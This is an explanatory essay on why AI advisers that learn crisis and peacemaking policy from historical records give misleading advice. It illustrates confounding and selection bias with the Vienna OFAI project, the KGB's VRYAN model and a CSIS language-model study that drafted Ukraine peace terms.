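# Why learning policy from the outcomes of past international crises misleads AI advisers

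## What it means to learn crisis policy from the historical record

An international crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders believe that something vital is at stake, that they have little time to respond and that war may follow. Political scientists have catalogued several hundred such confrontations since 1918, recording what set each one off, what the governments did and how it ended. A computer could use this catalogue to work out which actions tended to end well in which circumstances, then recommend those actions to a leader facing similar circumstances now.

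A record of what leaders did and what happened next is weak evidence about what would happen if a leader did the same thing today. Better algorithms do not fix this, because leaders chose their actions for reasons, many of which were never recorded.

The *crisis record* is the history of disputes and negotiations, kept as coded data or text, including the actions taken and how each case ended. A *decision-support agent* is an AI system that recommends or ranks actions for a human decision-maker but does not carry them out. *Policy* is used in its machine-learning sense of a rule for choosing an action in each situation, while *government policy* refers to what a foreign ministry calls its policy. *Offline learning* means learning a policy only from decisions already recorded, without trying actions to see what happens. Crisis advice has to be learned offline because no one can start wars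 just to find out which threats work.

### What the record contains

One widely used crisis record is the data set of the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project, which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld led for decades. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (2003), they define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time for response, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. During a war, when hostilities are already under way, an adverse change in the military balance replaces the third condition. An international crisis is a wider event in which disruptive dealings between two or more adversaries change in kind and grow more intense, hostilities become likely, and the clash challenges the structure of the international system,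 globally or in one region.

The current release, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, covers 1918 to 2021. It holds 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors, where a crisis actor is one state's experience of one crisis. It also sorts cases into 39 protracted conflicts, such as the one between India and Pakistan. The full data sets have more than 200 variables, according to the project's *Welcome to the ICB Data Viewer*, and every crisis also has a narrative summary. A machine can therefore learn the same history from tabular data or from prose.

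The International Crisis Behavior Project's 2003 codebook for crisis actors, *ICB List of States in the International System, 1918-2001*, explains 80 variables and illustrates many of them with real cases. One is the Panama Flag Crisis of January 1964, in which the United States and Panama clashed over control of the Panama Canal. Part of the table's row for the United States in that crisis follows.

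| Part of the row | What coders record | Entry for the United States, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Adversary and dispute | Panama; control of the Canal |
| Situation | Structure of the international system | 4: polycentrism, the code for 1963 onward |
| Situation | Nuclear capability | 4: developed, able to absorb a first strike and retaliate |
| Action | Principal crisis management technique | 7: several techniques, violence among them |
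| Outcome | Later tension between the adversaries | 2: no new crisis within five years |

The codebook gives the action and the outcome as worked examples, and the codes for the international system and nuclear capability follow from its general rules. In machine learning notation, the situation is *x*, the action is *a* and the outcome is *Y*.

A row like this leaves out what American officials privately expected Panama to do and which options they considered and dropped, because none of the 80 variables covers them. The column for a state's "major response" records only the single action that captures the main thrust of its behaviour. For the United States in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, that action is the naval quarantine of Cuba, so the column omits the private bargaining over American missiles in Turkey that went on at the same time.

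The outcome columns raise a different problem because there are several, and they can conflict. One records whether the actor saw the result as a victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat in achieving its basic goals. Another, shown in the table above, records whether the same adversaries had a new crisis within five years. The 1955–56 crisis between Israel and Egypt scores badly on this second measure, since the Suez-Sinai crisis followed in October 1956. Whoever builds a learning system has to define "success" by one of these columns or some mixture of them, and the system will then recommend whatever actions accompanied that outcome in past crises.

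The entries also change over time. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how historians' accounts moved from an American victory, won by brilliant crisis management, to a dangerous draw, reached partly through last-minute compromise and good luck. A system would learn different lessons from the case depending on whether it was described as a victory for firmness or a lucky compromise. The ICB coders revise their data too. When Brecher and Wilkenfeld released the 2003 version, they warned that corrections would sometimes change individual cases substantially, and advised users to delete the older files.

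Some columns record coders' judgments about cause and effect. For each crisis as a whole, coders grade how much outside powers helped to calm it, and they reserve the top grade for activity that was the single most important contributor. British mediation in the Shanghai Crisis of 1932 gets that grade. The grade may well be right, but the coders knew how the crisis ended when they assigned it. A system that trains on such a column learns the coders' judgments about what caused the outcome along with the facts.

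### Four ways to learn from it

The simplest way to learn policy from past crises is to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, here "success" and "failure". The designer fits a function that takes a situation and an action and returns a probability of success. In a new crisis, the system calculates this probability for each available action and ranks the actions by it. Fitting the function is ordinary statistics, but using the ranking as advice also requires assuming that changing the action in the function shows what changing it in the real world would do.

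A retrieval system measures how far the present situation (the *target case*) is from each past one (a *source case*), then reports what leaders did in the nearest few and how things turned out. A single retrieved case gives a historical analogy, while fifty give something closer to a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs across a class of comparable cases. Which cases the system retrieves depends on how distance is defined, so someone has to decide, for example, whether two crises with the same weapons but different regimes are near or far apart.

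Reinforcement learning suits problems in which one move leads to the next, as a threat leads to a counter-threat. An algorithm normally learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the highest total reward. In the offline version it gets only a fixed set of past sequences, each step of which consists of a situation *x*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next situation *x′*. A common method estimates a value for every action in every situation:

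Q(x, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(x′, a′) | x, a ]

In words, the value of an action is the average reward that immediately followed it, plus the value of the best action *a′* in the next situation, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 because it lies in the future. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. Shao (2025) notes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that most research on offline reinforcement learning is concerned with what happens when a policy leads outside the range of situations and actions in the data. That range is the record's *support*. Outside it, value estimates rest on the model's assumptions, and a maximising algorithm is prone to choose untested actions because their estimated values can be very high.

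The fourth route uses a large language model instead of a table. Such a model learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, including memoirs, treaties and histories of crises. An adviser built on one may draw on that general training alone, or its builders may train it further on diplomatic documents or supply relevant ones with the question. The model learns how writers connect blockades with what followed, and most of those writers knew the outcome. It never computes a success rate for blockades. Coverage is also uneven. In WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR report of May 2025, Benjamin Jensen complained that there are more cat videos and opinions about the Kardashians online than discussions of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Jensen directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

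### Seeing an action and choosing it

All four routes start from records of how things turned out when leaders took a given action in a similar situation. Statisticians write this as E[*Y* | *x*, *a*], the average outcome among cases where the situation was *x* and leaders took action *a*. A leader who asks for advice needs a different quantity, E[*Y* | *x*, do(*a*)], the average outcome to expect in situation *x* if the government chose *a* now. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an action that someone sets from outside, regardless of the usual reasons for taking it.

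These two quantities can lead to opposite conclusions. Shao gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. An algorithm given only prices and sales may conclude that higher prices increase sales, and therefore advise the airline to raise its prices all year.

Some invented numbers show how far wrong this can go. Take 200 days of sales, half of them in the holidays.

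| Season | Days at high price | Seats sold per day at high price | Days at low price | Seats sold per day at low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 90 | 180 | 10 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 60 | 90 | 80 |

In either row, the airline sells 20 fewer seats a day at the high price. But a record might omit the season. It would then show average sales of (90 × 180 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 168 seats on high-price days and (10 × 200 + 90 × 80) / 100 = 92 on low-price days, so the high price would appear to sell 76 extra seats. If the airline set the high price every day, it would sell an average of (180 + 60) / 2 = 120 seats, compared with (200 + 80) / 2 = 140 at the low price.

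The season here is a *confounder*, a factor that influenced both the action and the outcome, and it is a hidden one once the record omits it. Call it *u*. If *u* is the only such factor, the two quantities differ in a single place:

E[Y | x, a] = Σ P(u | x, a) · E[Y | x, a, u]

E[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ P(u | x) · E[Y | x, a, u]

Both sums run over the possible values of *u*. The first weights each season by how often it occurs among days with that price, so holidays get most of the weight when the price is high. The second weights each season by how often it occurs overall, because changing a price does not change the calendar. Anyone can compute the second sum if the data include *u*. Without *u*, more data of the same kind will not help, because even a million days of prices and sales would only give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

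The difference does not always matter. A forecaster who only wants to know whether a crisis will turn violent can use the first quantity, because the forecaster is not changing anyone's action. The two quantities are also the same if chance decided the actions, as in a medical trial, or if *x* already contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. For some of the remaining cases, Shao's thesis develops methods that use a third factor, which affects the outcome only by changing the action. Fuel costs are such a factor for ticket prices, but it is harder to find one for ultimatums.

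A crisis adviser needs to know how the choice of action would change the outcome. Each row of the historical record shows what followed the action a government took, but not the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same case under a different action.

It is easy to go from describing how states behaved to recommending moves without noticing the step, and people did so long before AI. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), a report for US Strategic Command, analysed the 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. It reduced each opening to three moves (the challenger's trigger, the defender's response, the challenger's counter-response) and examined when states answered violence with violence. From the patterns, it drew three "deterrence principles", one of which is that escalating in order to de-escalate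 is unlikely to work when the stakes are low. It is a careful study that discusses selection effects openly and tries to account for potential confounders. But its findings describe how states behaved after certain moves, while its principles are about which moves a commander should make. Whether the findings support the principles depends on whether the recorded variables captured what mattered, which those variables cannot show.

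Confounding is one of four problems with drawing advice from a crisis record. *Selection bias* is error that arises because cases enter the record for reasons related to their outcomes. *Small-sample error* is the difference, due to chance, between the average in a few cases and the average across a great many. *Non-stationarity* is change over time in how actions lead to outcomes, so that old patterns stop holding. Only small-sample error reliably shrinks as similar cases accumulate, and a record of 512 crises in 104 years grows by about five a year.

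### Who is trying it

WBGO reported in May 2025 that foreign ministries around the world were using AI for routine tasks such as speech-writing. For high-stakes decisions, researchers were still testing whether AI could help to draft peace agreements, prevent nuclear war and monitor ceasefires. The US State and Defense departments were experimenting with their own systems, and Britain was working on AI that plans negotiation scenarios. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was funding some of the experiments at CSIS, where Jensen said the practical use of AI in foreign policy decisions was still at a very early stage.

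On the military side, the line between use and experiment is blurrier. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence programmes that use, or probably use, language models for decision support. It reports that Defense Llama, Scale AI's adaptation of Meta's model, was deployed from November 2024 to generate courses of action and analyse adversaries. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude was running on a classified cloud, where its tasks included summarising intelligence. Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025, was a prototype for theatre-level planning and wargaming, with people overseeing its output. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed further contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop systems that can carry out multi-step planning tasks. Contracts show what a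 government hopes to get, but they are poor evidence that any commander has relied on the product in a crisis.

Some people who want AI in peacemaking say openly that they are learning from past cases. Mark Freeman, who runs the Institute for Integrated Transitions in Spain, told NPR that quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires have often been more successful than long, all-encompassing talks, and that AI could make fast negotiation even faster. He may be right, but enemies who can sign something quickly may also have been closer to peace to begin with, in which case their readiness for peace could explain both the speed and the success. The CSIS lab has gone further and trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties to look for terms that could end the war in Ukraine.

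## Three systems built on records of past conflicts

The peace-treaty experiment at CSIS has predecessors dating back to the Cold War, when the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a computer model that it expected to give warning of an American nuclear attack. From 1992, a research institute in Vienna trained programs on records of conflict and mediation, hoping to help governments avoid wars. To draw advice from the past, the KGB relied on its specialists to decide which facts mattered, the Vienna algorithms compared successful and failed attempts at peacemaking, and CSIS had a language model read treaties.

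### The Vienna project

Robert Trappl, in *Programming for Peace* (2006), recalls that defence agencies had funded AI research since the 1950s to fight wars better. He saw no reason why the same methods could not help people prevent or end wars. Trappl led the work at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI). In 1986 he proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly build an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) for handling crises. The institute later turned to learning from data.

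The project's most important data set was Confman, which Jacob Bercovitch had started in the mid-1980s at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Its entries stopped at 1995, but the researchers extended them to 2000 after an Austrian ministry picked their proposal as one of three winners out of 22. According to OFAI's *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars*, the enlarged version held 333 conflicts and 5,066 attempts to manage them, with 218 variables describing each attempt.

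A row in Confman covers less than a row in the ICB data because it describes a single attempt at mediation or negotiation. The average conflict has about 15 such rows, which share the same adversaries, the same dispute and much of the same history, so they are not 15 independent examples. This overlap can also inflate a program's test results. If a tester trains the program on 14 rounds of talks from one conflict and tests it on the 15th, it can do well just by recognising the conflict.

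The team's main tool for advice was the decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. At each step, the algorithm tries the available variables and keeps the one that best separates successes from failures. A common measure of how mixed a group is, called entropy, is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

where *p* is the share of successes. H is 1 when half the cases succeeded and 0 when all of them ended the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 mediation attempts succeeded. In 50 of the attempts the fighting had already paused, and 40 of those succeeded, against 10 of the other 50. Splitting the cases on this variable lowers H from 1 to 0.72. Splitting them on whether the mediator offered money, with 30 successes out of 50 against 20 out of 50, lowers it only to 0.97. The algorithm puts the pause in fighting at the top of the tree and then repeats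 the procedure inside each branch.

OFAI describes such trees as showing how much influence each variable has on success, and concludes that they can guide decision-makers towards more successful actions. That conclusion goes too far because the algorithm treats conditions a mediator cannot choose, such as arriving after the fighting has paused, and actions he can choose, such as offering money, alike as input variables. Much of what matters in mediation cannot be chosen. Bercovitch and Lee, using data on mediation from 1945 to 1995, linked the effectiveness of mediators' strategies to the nature of the issues, membership of a common bloc and trust in the mediator. A government can consider these when deciding whom to send, but it cannot set them at will. Even where a branch does concern an action, the tree gives only the observed average, E[*Y* | *x*, *a*].

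The OFAI team also trained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. A linear classifier gives each variable a weight and adds up the results. A neural network can also represent combinations of variables, such as a threat that helps against a weak opponent but backfires against a strong one. Diplomats tend to think that most of their knowledge is of such combinations. Yet the team found only minor differences in how well the networks and linear classifiers predicted. Either the combinations matter less than diplomats believe, or the data were too few and too noisy for the networks to find them. The second explanation seems more likely, but the comparison cannot show which is correct.

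On accuracy, OFAI reports only that the classifiers performed "significantly above chance". In statistics, this means that luck is unlikely to explain the result, not that the accuracy is high. With 5,000 independent cases, half of them successes, a program would pass the usual test by getting 51.4 per cent right. The real figure may have been much higher, but a minister deciding whether to rely on the program would want to know whether it was right 52 per cent of the time or 85 per cent.

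The closest published figures come from a different data set. Philip Schrodt, a political scientist whom OFAI lists among its partners, had already grown decision trees on the Butterworth collection of attempts to manage conflicts between states. In Schrodt's *Predicting interstate conflict outcomes using a bootstrapped ID3 algorithm* (1990), trees fitted to the whole collection classified 95 to 100 per cent of its cases correctly. When he grew trees on part of the data and tested them on other cases, average accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent. How good that is depends on how many kinds of outcome the trees had to distinguish. The drop of some 40 points is bad in any case, because it means much of the apparent skill came from fitting the trees to particular cases.

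Reducing the number of variables did not fix this. Schrodt found that he could cut the original 38 to five or fewer with almost no loss of accuracy, and the small trees still fitted the full data almost perfectly. Five variables with four possible values each make 1,024 combinations, enough to give nearly every case its own branch in a collection of a few hundred conflicts. A user who saw only the fitted tree would find a short, sensible-looking set of rules that matched almost all the past cases, and could not tell from the tree that it was right little more than half the time on new ones.

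Later work on civil wars found a similar result. In *Will We See Helping Hands?* (2014), Clayton and Gleditsch used information that an analyst could have had beforehand to predict whether a conflict would see mediation, and then whether the mediation would succeed. They report that their two-stage model did relatively well at predicting mediation but notably less well at predicting its outcome, which is the prediction an adviser needs.

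The Vienna team divided the record at the end of the Cold War and found that the decision trees for 1945–1989 and 1990–2000 differed significantly, according to OFAI. The later tree predicted better. Outcomes were also more predictable after 1989 with the neural networks. The researchers took this as progress, since a tree built for the right period predicts better than one built for all periods. It is also a warning, because a government that consulted the system in 1991 would have got rules drawn almost entirely from an era that had just ended. Trappl adds that some trees for single regions predicted better still. However, those trees rest on fewer cases, and the best score among several trees will be partly due to luck.

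The team did not expect a foreign minister to read decision trees, so it began work on an interface that would take a description of the present crisis and return the five most similar cases. The user could then see what had worked in those cases and how they differed from the present one. This kind of retrieval is more transparent than a decision tree, because the user sees real conflicts with names and dates and can object that one of them is nothing like the present case. Trappl also describes an interface for judging the risk that a crisis would escalate, which could help aid agencies prepare.

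But five cases are very few. If a method succeeded in three of the five, its observed success rate is 60 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent, even if the five were a random sample of comparable conflicts. They are not a random sample, because the program selects them for their similarity, and with 218 variables a designer can make almost any two conflicts count as similar or different. OFAI acknowledges that the interface still needed improvement and expert testing before wider release. The only reaction it reports is that political scientists seemed to like it.

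### VRYAN, the KGB's warning model

Most of what is publicly known about VRYAN comes from an American report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board spent a year studying whether Soviet leaders in the early 1980s had truly feared an American surprise attack, an idea American intelligence had dismissed in 1984. It went through hundreds of documents, held more than 75 interviews and concluded that the fear was real. The report remained secret for years, and some passages are still blacked out. Its few pages on VRYAN are an outsider's account and often use the word "reportedly".

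The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s. Its analysts were finding the balance between the superpowers increasingly hard to judge as Western technology advanced, and they reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that they could no longer assess it without a computer. The model's name was an acronym for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack". It was based on the premise that if the United States gained decisive overall superiority, it might be inclined to strike first. The program was meant to calculate when that moment was near.

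Its database held 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves, while economists and military experts from elsewhere in the government helped. The software combined all this into one number for the Soviet Union on a scale that fixed the power of the United States at 100, as the Board describes:

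| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score that the model gave by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo received reports every month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored sentence in the Board's report, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of such a fall. By this account, the score was 45 in 1984.

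Military and economic specialists developed VRYAN, and its elements reportedly reflected the factors that the Soviets judged decisive in the Second World War. The Vienna programs learned from the past in a different way. No algorithm estimated VRYAN's weights from outcomes, and none could have, because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack. The model's 40,000 entries contained the specialists' interpretation of one war, fought mostly without nuclear weapons.

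A two-element index with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the Soviet Union makes 120 units of steel for every 100 American ones, and 10 computers for every 100. If steel gets a weight of 0.7 and computers 0.3, the Soviet score is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 10 = 87, which is comfortably safe. If the weights are swapped, the same facts give 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 10 = 43, close to the critical line. With 40,000 elements, the choice of weights is harder to see but no less important. The Board had not seen the individual data elements, so its report cannot show whether the lessons of the Second World War raised or lowered the score.

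Even less evidence supported the thresholds. A forecaster can check a forecast of "70 per cent chance of rain" by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast. Nobody could check what a score of 40 meant in this way, because no state had ever fallen to 40 on this scale and then suffered, or escaped, a nuclear first strike.

Even if the score had been an excellent measure of relative power, it would have been a poor warning of attack. The Politburo needed to know what Washington intended, and the program simply assumed the link between American strength and American intentions. Nothing it calculated could count against that assumption. The assumption fit poorly with at least one historical case, since the United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Even with accurate military and economic data, the model could bring its users closer to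 a war that the other side was not planning.

The incoming information was also biased. KGB headquarters ordered its officers in the United States to look for evidence of an imminent attack, and the Board notes that this required a large VRYAN unit inside the KGB's station there. Officers ordered to find signs of an attack will tend to report more of them than a neutral observer would. The FBI noted that American agencies running double agents had sometimes passed along material on military programmes that could be taken as a sign of plans to strike first. It is not known whether any of it reached the computer.

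The evidence does not show that VRYAN nearly started a nuclear war. The Board states that how far VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". It found no sign that the model was part of Soviet military operational plans, or that the Politburo drew up contingency plans from the model's assessments. The leadership also had other reasons for alarm, including new American missiles in Europe that, by Soviet calculations, cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes.

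The Board's account of the model's influence is an informed guess. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and they may have given great credence to a program that was supposed to quantify the confusing strategic balance. Soviet doctrine also held that the side that struck first would have an overwhelming advantage. For leaders who believed this, a falling score was a reason to act early, when a mistake would have done the most harm.

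### The CSIS peace-agreement study

In *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and Ian Reynolds describe how the CSIS Futures Lab used a language model, rather than a table of outcomes or a set of weights, to draft settlements for the war in Ukraine. They gave the model the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, compiled by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden. They added 79 articles from major news outlets about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine, which they had gathered with Ukrainian researchers. The match between the number of agreements and Confman's 333 conflicts is a coincidence.

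In the published method, the lab loaded the documents onto Donovan, Scale AI's data-analysis platform, and used retrieval-augmented generation without retraining the model. A search component finds passages in a chosen collection that are relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Working from real text makes the model less likely to invent information. However, the model still draws on its original training, so a reader cannot easily tell which parts of an answer come from the treaties.

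The researchers asked their questions in a fixed order. They first asked what past agreements had in common, and the output listed security guarantees, territorial integrity, timetables, monitoring and economic development. They then had the model summarise the articles on Ukraine and name obstacles to a deal, partly to guard against confirmation bias. Next, they requested three draft agreements of increasing scope. They disliked a feature of the most ambitious draft, so they asked for a fourth.

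| Draft | Territory and troops | Security terms | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Ceasefire; Russian forces leave Ukraine; competing claims unresolved | No guarantees; nothing on NATO | No international monitoring or assistance |
| Moderate | Ceasefire, withdrawal and a buffer zone; Ukraine regains only part of its lost land | Non-aggression pact; Ukrainian neutrality | International monitoring; trade and energy ties |
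| Comprehensive | Russia leaves disputed areas and recognises Ukraine's sovereignty over them | Mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia | Accountability for war crimes; joint work against terrorism |
| Revised | Close to the comprehensive draft | No defence pact; non-aligned status, with freedom to join NATO later | Accountability for war crimes |

The mutual defence pact is the strangest item here because it would oblige Ukraine to help defend the country that had invaded it. CSIS calls the result problematic from a Ukrainian and Western point of view. The study does not explain where the idea came from, but one plausible source is the collection itself. Most wars since 1989 have been civil wars, and settling one often means bringing former enemies into one state and sometimes one army, so close security cooperation is a sensible clause in such a treaty. It is absurd between Kyiv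 and Moscow, but a system that looks for what ambitious peace agreements tend to contain would not necessarily exclude it.

The minimalist draft is less obviously odd. It has few clauses, but one of them takes every Russian soldier out of Ukraine, and Russia gets almost nothing in return, so a Russian negotiator would be unlikely to consider it minimal. At the start of its study, CSIS sets out a theory of bargaining in which settlements reflect the balance of power that the fighting has revealed. A treaty's text records the terms but usually leaves out who was winning when the parties accepted them. A model that is given only the terms can learn what settlements look like without learning why the parties accepted each one.

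To remove the defence pact, the researchers told the model to produce a deal closer to Ukraine's interests. The new draft contradicts itself, as they point out, by keeping Ukraine non-aligned while allowing it to join NATO. They also had to adjust their prompts because early drafts handled territory inconsistently. Negotiators often ask for drafts that suit one side, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the revised draft is no evidence that the historical record supports its terms, because the treaties were the same for both requests and the difference came from the researchers' instructions.

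CSIS judged the output mainly by whether it agreed with research on how wars end, and found that it often did. This suggests that the model can summarise research, but it is weak evidence that the advice is right, because the lab had used the same research to choose its data and design its questions, and the model's training data probably included much of it. The comparison did expose one flaw in the output, which described a growing emphasis on human rights in peace agreements, whereas the research that Jensen and Reynolds cite finds mounting pessimism since 2010 about including such terms. They conclude that researchers should always check a model's factual claims.

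CSIS also warns that without precise prompts, a model may default to compromises that serve neither American nor Ukrainian interests. It adds that models trained on past agreements cannot follow rapid political change without constant updates, and that the drafts gave little detail on how anyone would monitor or verify a settlement. CSIS recommends the method for brainstorming and comparing scenarios, with experts checking the results, and does not claim to have found the settlement most likely to work. This seems fair for drafting options, since a negotiator who reads four flawed drafts may still find a useful clause in one of them.

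The caveats do not mention that the collection consists of agreements that parties signed. It contains no talks that broke down, and this limits what anyone can learn from it about getting to a signature. Suppose that 80 per cent of the signed texts provide for monitoring. To know whether monitoring helps to predict a signature, a researcher also needs to know how often the drafts in failed talks provided for it:

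odds of signing, given the clause = overall odds of signing × (share of signed texts with the clause ÷ share of failed drafts with the clause)

The fraction compares the share of treaties that had the inspection clause, 80 per cent, with the share of failed drafts that had it, and the treaties supply only the first number. If 80 per cent of the failed drafts also had the clause, the fraction is 1 and the clause does not help predict success. If only 20 per cent did, finding the clause in a draft multiplies the odds of success by four. Even then, the clause may only be a sign that the parties already trusted each other enough to let inspectors in.

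A signed text also doesn't show whether the peace lasted. The study's advice on durability, such as the need to include Ukraine and Europe in the talks, has to rest on other research that followed agreements after the signing. Even an up-to-date collection of peace agreements would leave out the most relevant failure for this war, the talks in the spring of 2022, when Russian and Ukrainian negotiators exchanged drafts but never signed one.

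## Why recorded crises are not a fair sample of disputes

The treaty collection that CSIS used leaves out failed talks, while crisis data leave out disputes in which nobody made a threat. Suppose a government wants a neighbour's province but drops the idea after considering the neighbour's allies. The alliance deterred it, but the ICB data omit the case because the dispute never became a crisis.

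Political scientists use the term *general deterrence* for cases where an adversary never issues a challenge because it expects the costs to exceed the gains. In *immediate deterrence*, a defender that has already been challenged threatens to respond if the challenger goes further. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld note in their 2024 report for US Strategic Command that general deterrence has already failed once a crisis erupts and that, according to earlier research, the two kinds should succeed for different reasons. A system trained on crises has examples only of immediate deterrence.

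### Why credible threats fail more often in the record

In *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, accepts that in general deterrence a threat works better the more the other side believes it, but argues that this pattern reverses in a sample of crises. Before a crisis begins, a potential challenger can see whether the defender has an alliance with the threatened country, how close the two are and how many troops the defender has. The challenger uses this information to estimate how likely the defender is to fight.

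The challenger then decides whether to make a threat. Leaders who threaten in public and later back down suffer for it at home, a loss that Fearon calls an audience cost. Some invented numbers show how this cost keeps certain governments out of crises. Say a challenger gains 10 if the defender gives way at once, and loses 5 if it meets resistance and backs down. If *q* is the chance of resistance, a bluff is worth

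(1 − q) × 10 − q × 5

When *q* is 0.3, this comes to 5.5, so even a government with no intention of fighting has reason to bluff. When *q* is 0.9, it comes to −3.5. The defender's visible commitment then deters bluffing, and only a government willing to press on against resistance has reason to start a crisis.

Next, the defender decides whether to answer with a threat of its own. A bluff may be enough against a likely opportunist, so even defenders unwilling to fight will try one. Bluffing a determined challenger is more dangerous, so most defenders who threaten one are willing to fight. Threats are therefore most credible in crises that the challenger started despite expecting resistance, which are also the crises where threats are most likely to fail.

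In any one crisis, a more credible threat should be more likely to work, and Fearon does not claim that credibility does harm. The comparison across crises misleads because credible and doubtful threats are made against different opponents.

Fearon illustrates this with German decisions in two crises. In July 1914, German leaders were almost certain that Serbia would fight, thought that Russia might, and considered British intervention less likely. Russia's partial mobilisation convinced them that Russia would fight but did not stop them. They doubted Britain's warnings, yet when a clear one arrived on 29 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, twice urged Austria to show restraint, though by then it was too late. In 1903, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no resistance from the United States. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet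 in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it had no strong reason to think that he would go to war. In both crises, the less believable threat was more likely to work. But Fearon chose these cases to illustrate his theory, and his evidence for how likely Bethmann thought Russia was to fight comes largely from one assistant's diary.

### A thousand disputes

An invented example shows how the missing disputes affect the numbers. Of 1,000 disputes, the defender looks strongly committed in half and weakly committed in the rest.

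| | Strong commitment | Weak commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 500 | 500 |
| Challenger acts | 50 | 300 |
| Defender's threat stops the challenger | 10 | 180 |
| Success rate of threats in the crisis record | 20% | 60% |
| Challenger overturns the status quo | 40 | 120 |
| Status quo survives, all disputes | 92% | 76% |

The last row depends on two quantities:

P(status quo survives) = 1 − P(challenge) × P(threat fails | challenge)

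The overall success rate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 for strong commitment and 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 for weak commitment, where the first factor is the chance of a challenge and the second is the chance of failure once challenged. The crisis record has 350 rows, one for each challenge, so it supplies only the second factor. A classifier trained on it would associate visible commitment with a success rate 40 percentage points lower, and a system that ranked actions by this classifier would advise governments to look less committed.

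If the 500 strongly committed defenders took that advice and challengers then treated them like the others, these defenders would lose 120 disputes instead of 40. But the success rate in the crisis record would rise from 54 per cent (190 of 350) to 60 per cent (360 of 600), so anyone who evaluated the system on recorded crises would conclude that its advice had worked.

A strongly committed government that already faces a challenge can still reasonably infer from the 20 per cent figure that its opponent is probably serious. But the figure gives it no reason to soften its reply, because a softer reply cannot turn a determined challenger into an opportunist. The gap between 92 and 76 per cent may not be an effect of commitment, since strongly committed defenders may also differ from the rest in other ways.

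### Fearon's test on 58 cases

Fearon tested the argument's predictions on real crises in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), before he published the argument in full. He used 58 cases from 1885 to 1983, collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, in which a challenger threatened one state, the protégé, and another state, the defender, issued a counter-threat on its behalf. Political scientists call this *extended* immediate deterrence because the defender is protecting another state. Huth and Russett coded the counter-threat as a success in 34 cases and a failure in 24.

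If an alliance shows that a defender will fight, allied defenders should fight more often when deterrence fails. According to Fearon's theory, their threats should also fail more often, because only determined challengers will have confronted them. A good measure of the defender's interest should therefore have correlations of opposite sign in the two columns below. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

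| Measure visible before the crisis | Correlation with defender fighting (24 failures) | Correlation with threat succeeding (all 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with protégé | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Close to protégé geographically | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Share of defender's trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Share of protégé's arms imports | −0.20 | 0.14 |

Three of the four change sign. Arms transfers change in the opposite direction from the other two. Heavy suppliers were less likely to fight, perhaps because some governments send weapons to avoid sending troops. Trade is the exception. It was associated with a willingness to fight, which should have discouraged opportunists and left crises in which threats tended to fail. But when Fearon controlled for other factors, trade was associated with success, a result he calls anomalous.

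The evidence is weaker than the neat pattern suggests. With 58 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test, and none in the right-hand column does. After Fearon added controls, the alliance effect was significant but the geography effect was not. Huth and Russett had also reported the negative alliance result in 1984 and briefly suggested selection as the reason, so the theory was partly explaining a known result.

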